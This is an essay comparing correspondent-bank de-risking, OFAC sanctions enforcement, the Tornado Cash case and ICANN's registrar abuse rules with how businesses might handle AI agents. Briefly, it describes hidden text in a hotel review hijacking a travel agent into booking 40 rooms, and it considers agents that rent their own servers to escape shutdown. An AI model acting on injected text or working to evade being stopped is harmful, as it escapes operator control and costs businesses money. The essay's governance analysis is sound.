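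The critics are probably right that money laundering rules alone don't explain the decline, which started before the big fines. But the surveys and the timing suggest that enforcement made it worse, especially for small respondent banks. The export losses don't depend on the motive, because the furniture maker loses its dollar payments whether the New York bank closed the account out of fear of penalties or to save money.

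### Attempts to restore access

A respondent bank that improves its controls won't necessarily get its account back. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) describes correspondents as less willing to serve new respondents. A bank that has improved its controls may therefore still find no correspondent to take it on, which weakens the incentive to improve them.

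In its April 2023 strategy on de-risking, the US Treasury concluded that banks dropped clients mainly because the clients weren't profitable enough, and that foreign banks with few transactions were among the groups hurt most. It recommended more consistent supervision, better training for bank examiners and longer notice before some account closures, but left banks free to close the accounts. De-risking has continued since. Ryan (2026), in *Banks are derisking balance sheets, cutting crypto, exclusive survey finds*, reports that digital assets are now the banks' largest concern.

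Pacific island states have more direct help from a regional project, supported by the World Bank, that aims to keep them connected to correspondent banks. The Pacific Islands Forum's *2025 Annual Report for the Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* describes the number of correspondents as "unsustainably low" and a risk to the region's whole financial system. The project's success will be hard to measure, because a country that keeps its last correspondent might have kept it without help.

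Cheaper checks would help with small accounts. If sharing the work cut the cost of checking from $90,000 to $50,000, the correspondent in the example would again make money from the small respondent. Borchert and De Haas recommend central databases in which correspondents could verify a respondent's customers. Project Mandala, a BIS prototype, has the sender's bank check a payment once against all the relevant rules and attach a proof that the other banks can verify. The BIS has successfully tested it on sanctions screening and on rules about moving capital across borders, but this doesn't yet show that any correspondent would reopen an account because of it.

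The American "fair banking" measures rely on pressure instead. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what it called politicized or unlawful debanking, meaning refusals based on a customer's politics, religion or lawful business. It told regulators to stop using reputational risk as a reason for banks to drop customers. It also led the Small Business Administration to tell its lenders to find and reinstate customers they had wrongly refused. Such a duty is unusual, and it spares excluded customers from having to prove their case themselves.

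But the order deals with customers in the United States and does little for a bank in Sarajevo. It has also made refusals more contentious, but not rare. Thiruchelvam (2026), in *Amid debanking drama, banks try to say ‘no’, safely*, calls the ability to turn a customer away "a political football". Berry (2026), in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown*, reports that banks abruptly closed the accounts of more than 20,000 American consumers within a few months. The experts she cites think banks were responding to the administration's immigration policies, so the government may have been pushing banks to keep some customers while giving them reasons to drop others.

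Banks still don't have to explain why they close an account. Regulators have clarified that banks may give a reason, as long as they don't reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report. In *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, Pratt (2026) wants to make explanations compulsory. An explanation would at least let an honest customer correct a mistake. The eBay user whose agent stopped finding watches never got an explanation either.

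### From respondent banks to operators

The online travel company is like the Sarajevo bank, and its customers are like the furniture maker. When Birch refuses all of the company's bookings, it shuts out travelers it has never examined, who may not know how the agent behaves. Under the FATF's approach, Birch would check whether the travel company controls its agent properly and leave the company to deal with its own customers.

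Small operators would probably lose access before large ones. If examining an operator's controls costs a hotel $2,000, the expense is easy to justify for an operator that brings 10,000 bookings a month, but not for one that brings ten. A hotel group that had to examine every operator itself would have good reason to accept a few large ones and refuse the rest, however careful the small ones were. In the export study, customers suffered most when their bank had few correspondents, which suggests that users suffer most when their operator depends on only a few counterparties.

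The figures themselves don't apply to AI agents, because a traveler can usually do without an agent far more easily than an exporter can do without the banking system. If Alder blocks the agent, the traveler can book a room on Alder's website in five minutes, whereas the furniture maker can't open its own account with the American payment system. The difference is smaller for people who rely on an agent because of a disability, or for a small company that has rebuilt its purchasing around one.

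The counterparties' motives differ too. A correspondent bank mostly fears being punished for somebody else's crime, whereas Alder lost money on empty rooms. Banks' experience would be a much better guide if lawmakers began fining hotels and shops for what agents do on their sites.

A correspondent can also begin its checks with a respondent bank's license and supervisor, but an operator may have neither. Payment messages normally name the person paying, so the New York bank can refuse one suspicious customer and keep serving the others. Alder often couldn't do this with an agent's users.

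The bank data are least helpful on whether exclusion makes anyone more careful, because they measure payments, exports and jobs, which can all fall without any reduction in laundering. CPMI warns that when correspondents withdraw, they may push payments into channels with less regulation or none. If the furniture maker starts paying for its timber in cash through a middleman, the New York bank is rid of its risk, but nobody checks the payment any more.

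## Sanctions enforcement and over-compliance

The record fine that made correspondent banks reconsider their risks in 2014 was for breaching American sanctions. Sanctions law requires businesses to stop dealing with any person or company the government names, and penalizes those that don't. A business that refuses too many customers usually faces no penalty. Sanctions are therefore a good place to look for over-compliance, which means refusing permitted dealings for fear of breaking the rules.

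### How a listing cuts someone off

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, publishes the main sanctions list. Americans and American companies must freeze any property they hold for a listed person and stop doing business with that person, unless OFAC gives them a license. The listed person still owns the frozen money but can't spend it.

Civil liability is strict, so a business can owe a penalty even if it did not know its customer was on the list. Under the regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, only willful breaches carry criminal penalties. These penalties include a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

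The ban also covers companies that don't appear on the list. Under the 50% rule, OFAC treats a company as blocked if listed persons together own at least half of it, directly or through other companies. If a listed businessman owns 30% of a shipping firm and his listed brother owns 20%, American banks must freeze the firm's money. If a listed person owns half of a holding company that owns half of a hotel, the rule covers the hotel too, although the person's share of it is only a quarter.

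This rule closes the loophole that let the travel company escape Alder's ban by registering a second company. A listed owner gains nothing by registering a new company, because the ban covers it from its first day. But banks still have to find out who owns it. An owner can also sell down to 49%, although OFAC checks whether such sales are real. In 2025 it fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm that had managed an investment for a sanctioned Russian oligarch, more than $215 million. Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* describes that year's cases as OFAC's clearest warning yet against relying too much on corporate formalities.

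Under secondary sanctions, the United States can add a foreign company to its sanctions list, or cut a foreign bank off from its American accounts, for dealing with somebody already on the list, even if no American took part. Foreigners also may not cause Americans to break the rules, "wittingly or unwittingly", as CUS, a shipping organization in Cyprus, warns its members. A Turkish bank that needs dollars therefore has good reason to follow the American list, even though Turkish law doesn't require it to.

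An official listing is more open than most private refusals because anyone can look up the name and the listed person can apply for removal. eBay, by contrast, never told the watch collector why Muse had lost access. But a mistaken OFAC listing cuts a person off from every American company on the same day, while an operator that Alder refuses by mistake loses only its business with Alder.

### The penalty grid

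OFAC starts from a base penalty, which depends on whether the case is egregious and whether the business reported itself voluntarily. According to JD Supra's *Applying OFAC's Sanctions Enforcement*, OFAC decides whether a case is egregious mainly by asking whether the business acted willfully or recklessly and whether it knew what was happening. It also considers the harm to the sanctions' purpose and the kind of business involved.

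| Base penalty for each violation | Reported voluntarily | Not reported voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the transaction's value, up to $188,850 | The schedule amount, up to $377,700 |
| Egregious | Half the legal maximum | The legal maximum |

For most sanctions programs, the legal maximum penalty is $377,700 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* set out schedule amounts, which rise in steps with the size of the transaction. A $6,000 sale, for example, counts as $10,000. These 2025 dollar figures still apply because a lapse in government funding left no inflation figure for October 2025, and OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* called off the 2026 increase.

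OFAC then raises or lowers the base penalty according to the circumstances, including how good the business's compliance program was, what it fixed and how well it cooperated.

### A broker that left its firewall off

TradeStation, an online broker in Florida, let customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea make 481 trades worth $4,442,645 between June 2021 and June 2022. In March, OFAC (2026) announced a settlement over these trades and described how they happened.

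The broker TradeStation had two systems for blocking customers by location. The first was a firewall, which an employee switched off to install an update and forgot to switch back on. The second checked the customer's internet address at login, but since 2018 new software for the mobile app had been passing along the address of TradeStation's own U.S. server instead, so every mobile customer appeared to be in the United States.

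TradeStation also paid for a daily alert about blocked login attempts. In September 2021 an employee let the subscription lapse, and for more than eight months nobody acted on the missing alerts. The company also had a tool for testing its blocks, but other companies' systems were stopping the test traffic before it arrived. TradeStation dropped the tool that November without replacing it.

OFAC judged the case not egregious and accepted that TradeStation had reported itself voluntarily. The base penalty was half the value of the trades, or $2,221,322, and OFAC settled for half of that, $1,110,661.

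The base penalty would have been much higher in any other box of the grid. The average trade was worth about $9,200, for which the schedule amount is $10,000. If every trade had been that size and TradeStation had not voluntarily disclosed them, the base penalty would have been $4.81 million. In an egregious case, it would have been at least $181.7 million without voluntary disclosure and half that with it. Disclosure therefore roughly halves the base penalty, and avoiding a finding of recklessness can cut it by a factor of almost forty.

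The settlement also shows that a compliance program can count both for and against a business. OFAC faulted TradeStation for leaving serious gaps open for about a year after it received a cautionary letter about other problems in its location blocking. OFAC also gave the company credit for prompt repairs, cooperation and the small share of its trades involved. OFAC didn't put a figure on each factor, so outsiders can't tell how much the repairs alone reduced the settlement amount.

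An AI agent could easily recreate the fault in the mobile app. If an agent runs in a Virginia data center, a shop sees a Virginia IP address even when the user is in Tehran. The shop would need the operator to pass on the user's location, and would have to trust that it was accurate.

### Paying more for silence

IMG Academy, a Florida school and sports training center, took tuition from two parents on the sanctions list. National Law Review points out that a basic check would have caught the problem, because the parents' names matched the list and the school invoiced them directly. The school disclosed the payments, but OFAC was already investigating, so the disclosure didn't count as voluntary. Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026) reports that the school settled 89 violations for $1,720,000, which equaled the base penalty because the factors for and against the school balanced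 out.

If the school had come forward first, the base penalty would have been no more than $860,000, because OFAC's discount for self-reporting is at least 50%. OFAC opened an online portal in February 2026 to encourage more businesses to report themselves, according to Appel (2026). Arlen's reasoning suggests that such a discount doesn't always make monitoring worthwhile.

Gracetown, a New York property manager, did much worse. Mondaq's *OFAC Assesses $7M Civil Monetary Penalty Against Property Management Company* (2025) reports that it accepted 24 payments for a company owned by the Russian oligarch Oleg Deripaska, and that OFAC fined it $7,139,305, close to the maximum. Arnold & Porter's *OFAC Imposes Penalty on Gracetown for Sanctions Violations* (2025) notes that a clean history and some cooperation did not reduce the fine. OFAC had told Gracetown directly about the sanctions before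 Gracetown took the money, and Alder's letter to the travel company would matter in much the same way under negligence law.

Individuals also pay for sanctions violations. In February 2026, an American who had helped run four Syrian real estate companies agreed to pay $3,777,000 for 20 violations that OFAC called egregious and that the person had not voluntarily disclosed. If the flat maximum of $377,700 applied to each violation, the settlement was exactly half of the $7,554,000 total.

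### Why refusing everyone can make sense

TradeStation earned less than $2,000 from the 481 trades, or about $4 each, and paid about $2,300 in penalties for each one. Suppose a broker with the same figures can't tell prohibited trades from lawful ones in some group of customers. It should refuse the whole group if more than about one trade in 550 would lead to a penalty, even though the rest are legal. Better screening would let it keep the lawful customers, but screening also costs money, and those customers bring in only about $4 a trade.

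Large penalties are rare. Sidley counts 11 settlements and three penalty notices in 2025, worth more than $265 million in total, and the $215 million GVA Capital penalty made up about 81% of that. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) counted five enforcement actions so far this year. A business that knows about the GVA Capital case is likely to overestimate its own risk. *Going Fishing versus Hunting Whales*, by Bryan Early and Keith Preble, describes an earlier shift in the same direction, when OFAC moved from many small fines toward fewer and much larger ones, often against foreign banks. Fewer, larger fines give a small business less idea of what ordinary care looks like.

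*Freeze!*, a study of German banks by Matthias Efing, Stefan Goldbach and Volker Nitsch, shows that sanctions can move business as well as stop it. It compares banks' offices in Germany, which had to follow the sanctions, with the same banks' offices abroad, which often did not. After sanctions on particular people and companies, the offices in Germany cut their business with the countries concerned, while some foreign offices expanded theirs. The cuts are only suggestive evidence of over-compliance, because a country's total includes the listed parties whom the banks had to drop. The study is better evidence of displacement, since customers could keep borrowing from the same bank through an office with looser rules.

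Charities complain most about over-compliance. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, about two thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with banks, such as delayed transfers, extra demands for documents and closed accounts. The survey relied on the charities' own reports, and some of the banks may have had good reasons for their actions.

In December 2022, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which exempts humanitarian aid from the UN's asset freezes. The United States soon added similar exemptions to many of its own programs. A bank that passes on money for a clinic now runs much less legal risk, but it still has to check that the money is for a clinic. If a $20,000 transfer earns the bank $40 and the check costs $100, the bank loses money even when the legal risk is zero.

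That makes the resolution unlikely to have a large effect on small payments, though it could matter for big aid agencies whose transfers are worth checking. A rise in total aid payments since 2022 wouldn't show whether the resolution helped, because needs also changed. For example, war broke out in Sudan four months after the vote. A fairer test would compare how often banks delayed or refused similar transfers before and after the exemption, including some transfers it didn't cover.

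### Judges without bank cards

The United States first sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in September 2020 and lifted those sanctions in April 2021. It began sanctioning officials again in February 2025, over the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. *Stängda konton* (Andersen, 2026) reports blocked credit cards, frozen bank accounts and interrupted digital services among the court's judges and prosecutors. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* that Expedia had canceled his booking at a hotel in France and that he had lost his accounts with companies such as Amazon and PayPal.

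Expedia, Amazon and PayPal are American and have to obey the sanctions, so much of this isn't over-compliance. A European bank that closes a judge's euro account is over-complying, since European law doesn't require it to. It may fear secondary sanctions or not want to check every payment for an American connection. The judge loses the service whether or not the law required it. Three ICC judges sued the Trump administration in June 2026 and called the sanctions a "financial death penalty", according to Israel National News' *ICC judges sue Trump administration to overturn 'unlawful' US sanctions* (2026).

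On October 9 the administration sanctioned the whole court. Quell (2026) reports in *‘Piece by piece’* that the order cuts the court off from American banks, technology companies and the dollar, and gives American businesses six months to end their dealings with it. By December 2 the court faced "the imminent prospect" of losing basic banking, according to Amnesty International USA's *EU* (2026). Amnesty is campaigning for the court, so it has reason to stress the danger. But if European banks do drop the court before the American deadline in April 2027, they will be acting more out of fear than any legal duty.

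The European Union could use its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister calls this the "nuclear option". Banks would then risk a penalty whether they complied with the sanctions or violated them. That should reduce needless refusals, but a bank that can't satisfy both the EU and the United States might avoid anyone connected with the court.

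These sanctions punish the court for its investigations, and several American allies reject them. An official listing therefore shows what one government wants to stop, but it doesn't prove misconduct. Similarly, a hotel's refusal to deal with an agent doesn't prove that the agent is faulty.

### Tornado Cash

OFAC's listing of Tornado Cash is the closest precedent for excluding software that nobody controls. Tornado Cash is a mixer, which hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, into a pool with other people's deposits and receives a secret code. The user can later withdraw 1 ether to a new address by proving that they know the code, without revealing which deposit it belongs to. Anyone can see the deposits and withdrawals but can't match them.

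Small programs on the blockchain, called smart contracts, run the pools. In 2020 the developers gave up the power to change the main contracts, so nobody could alter them, switch them off or turn a user away.

OFAC added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list on August 8, 2022, including the addresses of these contracts. It said users had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The $7 billion was roughly everything that had passed through the mixer. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, could link only about $1.5 billion to crime. Some of the rest was surely criminal too, but many people had ordinary reasons for using a mixer, such as donating to Ukraine without publicly revealing how much money they had.

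After OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, lawful users needed a license to withdraw their own money. Somebody then began sending small amounts from Tornado Cash to celebrities, who couldn't refuse them. Under strict liability, those celebrities had arguably received money from a blocked source. OFAC said it wouldn't make such cases a priority, but some cryptocurrency websites blocked the recipients' addresses anyway.

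*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked Tornado Cash's deposits, withdrawals, balances and first-time users on three blockchains from January 2020 to June 2025. The contracts kept running after OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, but use fell sharply. The pools for large sums emptied first. Small pools declined more slowly, perhaps because their users had less to lose. Use had not recovered by June 2025, three months after OFAC lifted the sanctions.

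The sanctions are the most likely cause of the fall because it was so fast, although cryptocurrency prices also dropped in 2022 and the project's website went offline. The lack of a recovery is harder to interpret because one of the developers was about to go on trial, which could have scared users away even without the sanctions.

*On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found signs that some users had moved to a similar mixer that wasn't on the sanctions list. It also looked at 487 addresses behind deposits in the first weeks after the listing, and only 75 of them had deposited before. The other 412 may have belonged to new users, but new addresses are free, and the paper suggests that people were using them to get around exchanges' bans on addresses linked to Tornado Cash. If so, they were resetting their identities by switching addresses.

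According to the same paper, Ethermine stopped processing Tornado Cash transactions, though it had processed more of them than any other miner. Miners were the businesses that added transactions to the Ethereum blockchain at the time. Other miners kept processing them, so Ethermine's refusal couldn't block a transaction permanently. The sanctions worked by frightening people and companies around the software.

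### The court ruling and the developers

Six users of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, supported by the exchange Coinbase, sued over the sanctions that the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) had placed on it. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in their favor. The sanctions statute lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges held that property must be something a person can own, and that owning something means being able to keep others from using it. Nobody could stop others from using Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts, so the contracts weren't property and OFAC had no power to block them. The judges recognized the danger of software beyond anyone's control but left it to Congress to change the law.

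The ruling doesn't protect smart contracts that somebody can still alter. It also left open what OFAC could do about the people behind Tornado Cash, a crypto mixer. OFAC removed the mixer from its sanctions list in March 2025.

Prosecutors had meanwhile brought criminal cases against the developers. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. In New York, prosecutors charged Roman Storm with conspiring to launder money, to evade sanctions and to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. They argued that he kept running the website and profiting from the project after he knew criminals were using it. Storm countered that he had written software and couldn't control who used it.

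In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm on the licensing charge, which carries up to five years, and couldn't agree on the other two. He asked the judge to throw out the conviction. In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on the two undecided charges.

Bitcoin Fog, an older mixer, held its customers' bitcoin itself, so whoever ran it could have turned a customer away. The difficulty was proving who that was. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld Roman Sterlingov's conviction, finding the forensic evidence that tied him to the service reliable enough. Storm's case was different because his identity was known and the dispute was over what he could have done.

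Pursuing the people behind the code can punish them and deter others, but it can't fix the code. Even if Storm had wanted to block North Korean hackers from the pools in 2022, he could only have blocked them from the website, and they could still have used the contracts directly. Nobody could control the contracts after the developers gave up control in 2020. A law meant to prevent similar cases would do better to address the decision to give up control than to wait for harm.

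The same reasoning could apply to a developer who releases an agent with no way to stop it. Most agents are easier to stop than Tornado Cash, though, because somebody has to pay for the computer they run on. Users of Tornado Cash paid for each transaction themselves, and thousands of computers around the world kept the contracts available. An agent would be nearly as hard to stop only if it could earn money and rent its own servers. Open-weight models are already beyond their developers' control, but each running copy still has an operator.

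### Getting off the list

A listed person or company can ask OFAC for removal, directly or through an authorized representative, and so can the representative of listed property such as a ship. The applicant must show either that OFAC never had a sufficient basis for the listing or that circumstances have changed, for example because the person has sold a company or left a job. An ICC judge might be able to show changed circumstances by resigning, but that would give the American government what it wants.

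Since June 29, 2026, applicants seeking removal from sanctions lists have used an online portal that asks for the basic facts at the start. OFAC (2026) expects this to replace rounds of questionnaires that delayed decisions. Applicants can also request a "courtesy document" with some of the information behind their listing, but not anything classified or privileged. Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Launches Online Reconsideration Portal for Seeking Removal from Sanctions Lists* (2026) notes that the burden of proof hasn't changed. Applicants must still answer the full case against them, even if they have seen only part of it. Troutman Pepper Locke's *From Designation to Delisting* (2026) adds that a rejected applicant can try again only with new arguments or evidence.

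The regulation sets no deadline for a decision. Tornado Cash was on the list for two years and seven months and came off after a lawsuit. OFAC also removes names on its own initiative, as it did with 76 outdated entries in June 2026 and 84 more names in July. According to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*, the second group included dead people, defunct companies and targets from more than twenty years ago, and some of their entries had too little information for proper screening. If an entry gives a bank only a name, the bank may stop every customer who shares it.

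Customers refused through over-compliance, such as a charity whose bank has become nervous, can't apply for removal from the sanctions list because they aren't on it. They have to persuade the bank, since the formal appeal is for people the government named.

### Dealings that never took place

American businesses must tell OFAC within 10 business days when they freeze property. They must also report transactions they reject because completing them would break sanctions rules, according to eCFR's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations*. They don't have to report lawful transactions they turn down out of caution.

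Suppose a bank receives 1,000 requests to send money to a poor country under partial sanctions, and 10 of them involve listed persons. The bank reports those 10 and refuses the other 990 because checking them is too expensive. OFAC's records show 10 correct decisions. By the next year, 700 of the refused customers have stopped asking, so even the bank's own count of needless refusals falls from 990 to 290, although nobody has regained access.

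Published penalties are a small and unusual sample of violations. OFAC doesn't learn of every breach, and it handles many of those it finds with a private letter. TradeStation's 2021 warning became public only because the company broke the rules again. A business that received a similar letter, fixed its software and never had another problem wouldn't appear in the enforcement record. Counting penalties therefore can't show how often the threat of a penalty made a business more careful.

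## How domain registrars handle abuse, and what intervention achieved

There is better evidence on whether enforcement works for internet domain names than for sanctions, because public records show each name's registration date, the company that sold it and whether it still works. Since April 2024, the companies that sell most of these names have had a contractual duty to act when a customer uses one for fraud.

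### The chain from ICANN to the registrant

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit that coordinates domain names, has contracts with registries and registrars. Each registry keeps the master database for an ending such as .com or .org, and registrars sell the names. Some registrars also sell through resellers. The customer who holds the name is the registrant.

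Suppose a bakery buys a .com name from its web designer. The designer resells names for a registrar, which enters the bakery's name in the database of Verisign, the company that runs .com. If somebody reports the bakery's site for fraud, ICANN has no contract with the bakery or the designer, so it can't penalize either. It can only press the registrar, which can suspend the name. A registrar may leave the investigation to its reseller, but ICANN's *Advisory* on the 2024 duty requires the registrar to show what the reseller did.

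A registrar suspends a domain name by setting a status called clientHold. Browsers and mail servers can then no longer find the name, but the site's files stay on the hosting company's servers.

### The duty to act

The duty covers five kinds of abuse: phishing, malware, botnets (networks of infected computers under an attacker's control), pharming (secretly redirecting people to fraudulent sites) and spam that delivers any of the others. It does not cover copyright complaints. Because the list is short, registrars don't have to judge whether an article is libelous or a shop's products are good.

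A registrar must act promptly once it has "actionable evidence", meaning enough readily available information to reasonably conclude that someone is using the domain name for abuse. A screenshot of a fake bank login page, with the page's full address, would normally qualify. If a report is incomplete, the registrar must still investigate, and should consider information it can easily check, such as the customer's account history. It must do what is reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt the abuse, taking into account how severe the harm is and who else the remedy might hurt.

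ICANN sets no deadline for registrars to act on abuse. In one of its examples, a registrar acts within two business days to suspend a five-day-old domain name that imitates a bank, but ICANN calls this an illustration and expects faster action when harm is imminent. A registrar that fails to act gets a breach notice. If it doesn't fix the breach in time, it can lose its accreditation, which it needs to sell names under any of the domain endings ICANN oversees.

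### One phishing report

On July 1, 2026, someone reported a site to Trustname, an Estonian registrar, describing a script on the site and signs that it was collecting visitors' data. According to ICANN's *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026), Trustname confirmed that it had all the information it needed by July 2, then took nine more days to reach a conclusion.

ICANN intervened on July 8 and demanded an answer within a week. On July 11 Trustname replied that it had confirmed the abuse, which included phishing and the theft of payment card details, and had suspended the domain. The domain still worked on July 13. The next day Trustname said it had accidentally lifted the suspension and had now restored it, but ICANN found the domain still active. Trustname finally suspended it after another message from ICANN, about two weeks after the original report.

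Trustname blamed its delay on staff handling reports in the order they arrived. That could explain one delay, but Trustname had already told ICANN, in response to a June breach notice, that it was giving phishing priority. That earlier notice, *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026), dated June 26, describes domain names that impersonated banks and a tax agency. Trustname suspended them several weeks after the first reports, and only after ICANN had contacted it. It had also asked the person who reported them for evidence that was already in the reports.

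The registrar Trustname sold slow handling of abuse complaints as part of its service. It called itself "bulletproof", and Murphy (2026), who covers the domain industry on his blog Domain Incite, reports that its website promised to act against a domain name only after court orders from three jurisdictions. He also reports that ICANN accused Trustname of giving a customer who was spreading malware three days to move the name to another registrar.

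ICANN terminated Trustname's accreditation on August 27, after four breach notices in 78 days. NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) calls this the first termination for this kind of abuse. ICANN had two separate grounds. Trustname had missed a deadline for curing a breach, and it had exceeded the three breaches within 12 months that allow termination. But Trustname had fewer than 1,500 domain names and advertised its resistance, so the case is weak evidence of how ICANN would treat a registrar that had ten million names and didn't advertise resistance.

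### Two years of enforcement

ICANN rarely issues a formal breach notice. ICANN (2026) counted 463 investigations under the new duty between April 2024 and early December 2025, but only four breach notices. By April 2026 there had been nearly 530 investigations. According to ICANN figures relayed in NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, ICANN had resolved more than 480 of them, and the investigations had contributed to action against more than 25,000 abusive names, or nearly 50 per investigation.

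Most abuse complaints to ICANN never become investigations. From July 2025 to June 2026, ICANN closed about 14,000 abuse complaints about registrars and rejected 97% of them as invalid. An unusually high 6,045 came in May, but the share is still 95% without them. A complaint can be invalid even if the site is harmful. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Twelve-Month Trends on DNS Abuse Reporting* explains that ICANN closes a complaint if, for example, the sender can't show that they went to the registrar first, or if the name has a country ending such as .de, over which ICANN has no enforcement authority.

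Complaints may also miss the worst registrars, since phishing victims seldom know which registrar sold the domain. In April 2026 ICANN presented a *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026) for finding failures that neither complaints nor audits reveal. Registrars usually lose accreditation for reasons unrelated to abuse. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026) for April lists eleven terminations, mainly over unpaid fees.

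### Checking a customer's other names

A phisher who loses one domain name may have many more. GNSO, which drafts ICANN's policy on generic domain endings, notes in its *Preliminary Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025) that campaigns often use dozens or hundreds of related names. Draft rules that GNSO (2026) published in August would require a registrar with good evidence against one name to investigate the customer's other names.

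Commenters broadly supported this but worried about innocent domain names. In CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks*, Fatima Cambronero distinguishes between the evidence needed to start a check, to link another name to the customer or campaign, and to act against that name. Names on the same server may have different owners. Internet providers also asked ICANN to measure false positives, appeals and reinstatements when it reviews the policy, which would show whether registrars were over-complying.

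The hotel group Cedar skipped Cambronero's last step. The other companies shared a supplier with the travel company, which was a good reason to examine their agents, but Cedar refused all of those agents without examining any.

Governments want the new checks in force before ICANN adds its next round of domain endings, according to Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen*. They also want registrars to verify a customer's contact details before a new domain name starts working. Registrars currently have 15 days to do this, which does little to stop phishing sites that can do their damage in an afternoon.

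### Moving the customers of a failed registrar

If a registrar's names stopped working when it lost its accreditation, ICANN could punish it only by harming its customers. ICANN avoids this by moving the names to another registrar. Registrars have to deposit copies of their registration data in escrow, so ICANN can move the names even if the old registrar refuses to help.

ICANN's *De-Accredited Registrar Transition Procedure* (2013) lets the old registrar propose a successor. ICANN can reject the proposal if the two companies are related, or if the old registrar would keep managing the same customers as a reseller. Otherwise, a terminated registrar could continue the same business under another name.

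If there is no suitable proposal, ICANN chooses the successor. When more than 1,000 names are involved, it generally invites bids and scores them on criteria such as experience and customer service. Among bidders who pass the same threshold, the one offering the highest payment wins. The payment first covers whatever the old registrar owes ICANN, and the old registrar receives the rest. This reduces the penalty, since a company that loses its accreditation for tolerating phishing could still be paid for its customers.

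Customers pay nothing for the move and keep their expiry dates, though ICANN's *Bulk Transfers* says the new registrar may stop them from moving again for 60 days. The new registrar pays the registry a flat $50,000 to transfer more than 50,000 names (ICANN, 2023).

The arrangement works even for large numbers of names. In 2008 ICANN ended the accreditation of EstDomains, another Estonian registrar, after learning that its president had convictions for credit card fraud, money laundering and forgery. iTnews' *ICANN to transfer 281,000 domains to new registrar* reports that the names went to Directi, an Indian company, at no charge to their owners. At today's flat fee, moving 281,000 names under a single top-level domain would cost about 18 cents each.

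Transferring a terminated registrar's customers can still go wrong. ICANN (2021) acknowledged that insolvency proceedings delayed the termination of Net 4 India, and therefore the rescue of its customers. When ICANN terminated 0101 Internet in January 2026, it alleged that the company hadn't been depositing its registration data, which complicated the transfer of about 1,200 names. If the data is missing, ICANN can sue for it, let the old registrar keep serving existing customers for a while, or in the worst case let names expire. A transfer also moves phishers along with the other customers, so the new registrar has to find them.

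When Birch refused all dealings with the travel company, nobody had made a similar plan for the company's customers. Birch could have honored their existing reservations and let another agency take them over. That would be harder than moving a domain name, which is a short standard record, because an agent may hold a user's passwords, payment details and half-finished tasks, and the user should have a say in who gets them.

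### Names registered for abuse and sites that were hacked

ICANN's advisory contrasts two phishing reports that call for different remedies. In one, the domain name is five days old, the customer is new, and the site contains only a fake bank login page. The customer almost certainly bought the name for phishing, so the registrar suspends it. The registrar may also lock the name to keep the customer from moving it to a more tolerant registrar.

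In the other case, the phishing page is on city.autobrand.tld, part of a three-year-old site for a chain of car dealers. An attacker has probably broken into one dealer's pages. The registrar can only suspend all of autobrand.tld, which would cut off the company's email and every other dealer's pages. So it tells the company about the phishing page and sets a deadline for removing it.

The same distinction applies to agents. Suppose a ticket tout builds an agent to reserve rooms under false names and resell them. Warning the tout before blocking the agent would only give the tout time to open new accounts. Suppose instead that an attacker hides text in an online hotel review, and the travel company's agent reads it and books 40 rooms at Alder. The travel company is a victim too, and Alder can help most by sending it the booking records so that it can find the hostile text.

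Alder should probably still suspend a hijacked agent for a short time, because the text that misled one copy of the agent may mislead the others. The car company's case is different because its other pages are safe while it cleans up one of them. During the suspension, Alder can keep taking bookings from the travel company's staff by phone, and it should let the agent back in soon after the repair.

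The tout could claim that an attacker had hijacked its agent. To check, Alder could ask for the log of what the agent had read and look at the account's age and earlier bookings. In July, ICANN similarly asked Trustname whether its investigation had found that the customer knew about the phishing. Honest operators can also be careless. If the same trick works on the travel company's agent three times, Alder has good reason to treat the company more harshly, even though it never meant any harm.

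### Where abusers go next

Suspending domain names does little good if abusers can easily replace them. Liu and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, combined registration records with collections of spam to study two crackdowns. In December 2009, China's registry began requiring paper applications and identity documents for .cn names. Spammers largely stopped registering them, but many moved to other endings, especially Russia's .ru. In late 2010, eNom, a large American registrar, agreed to take down rogue online pharmacies identified by the monitoring company LegitScript, but the pharmacies could buy new names from eNom's competitors.

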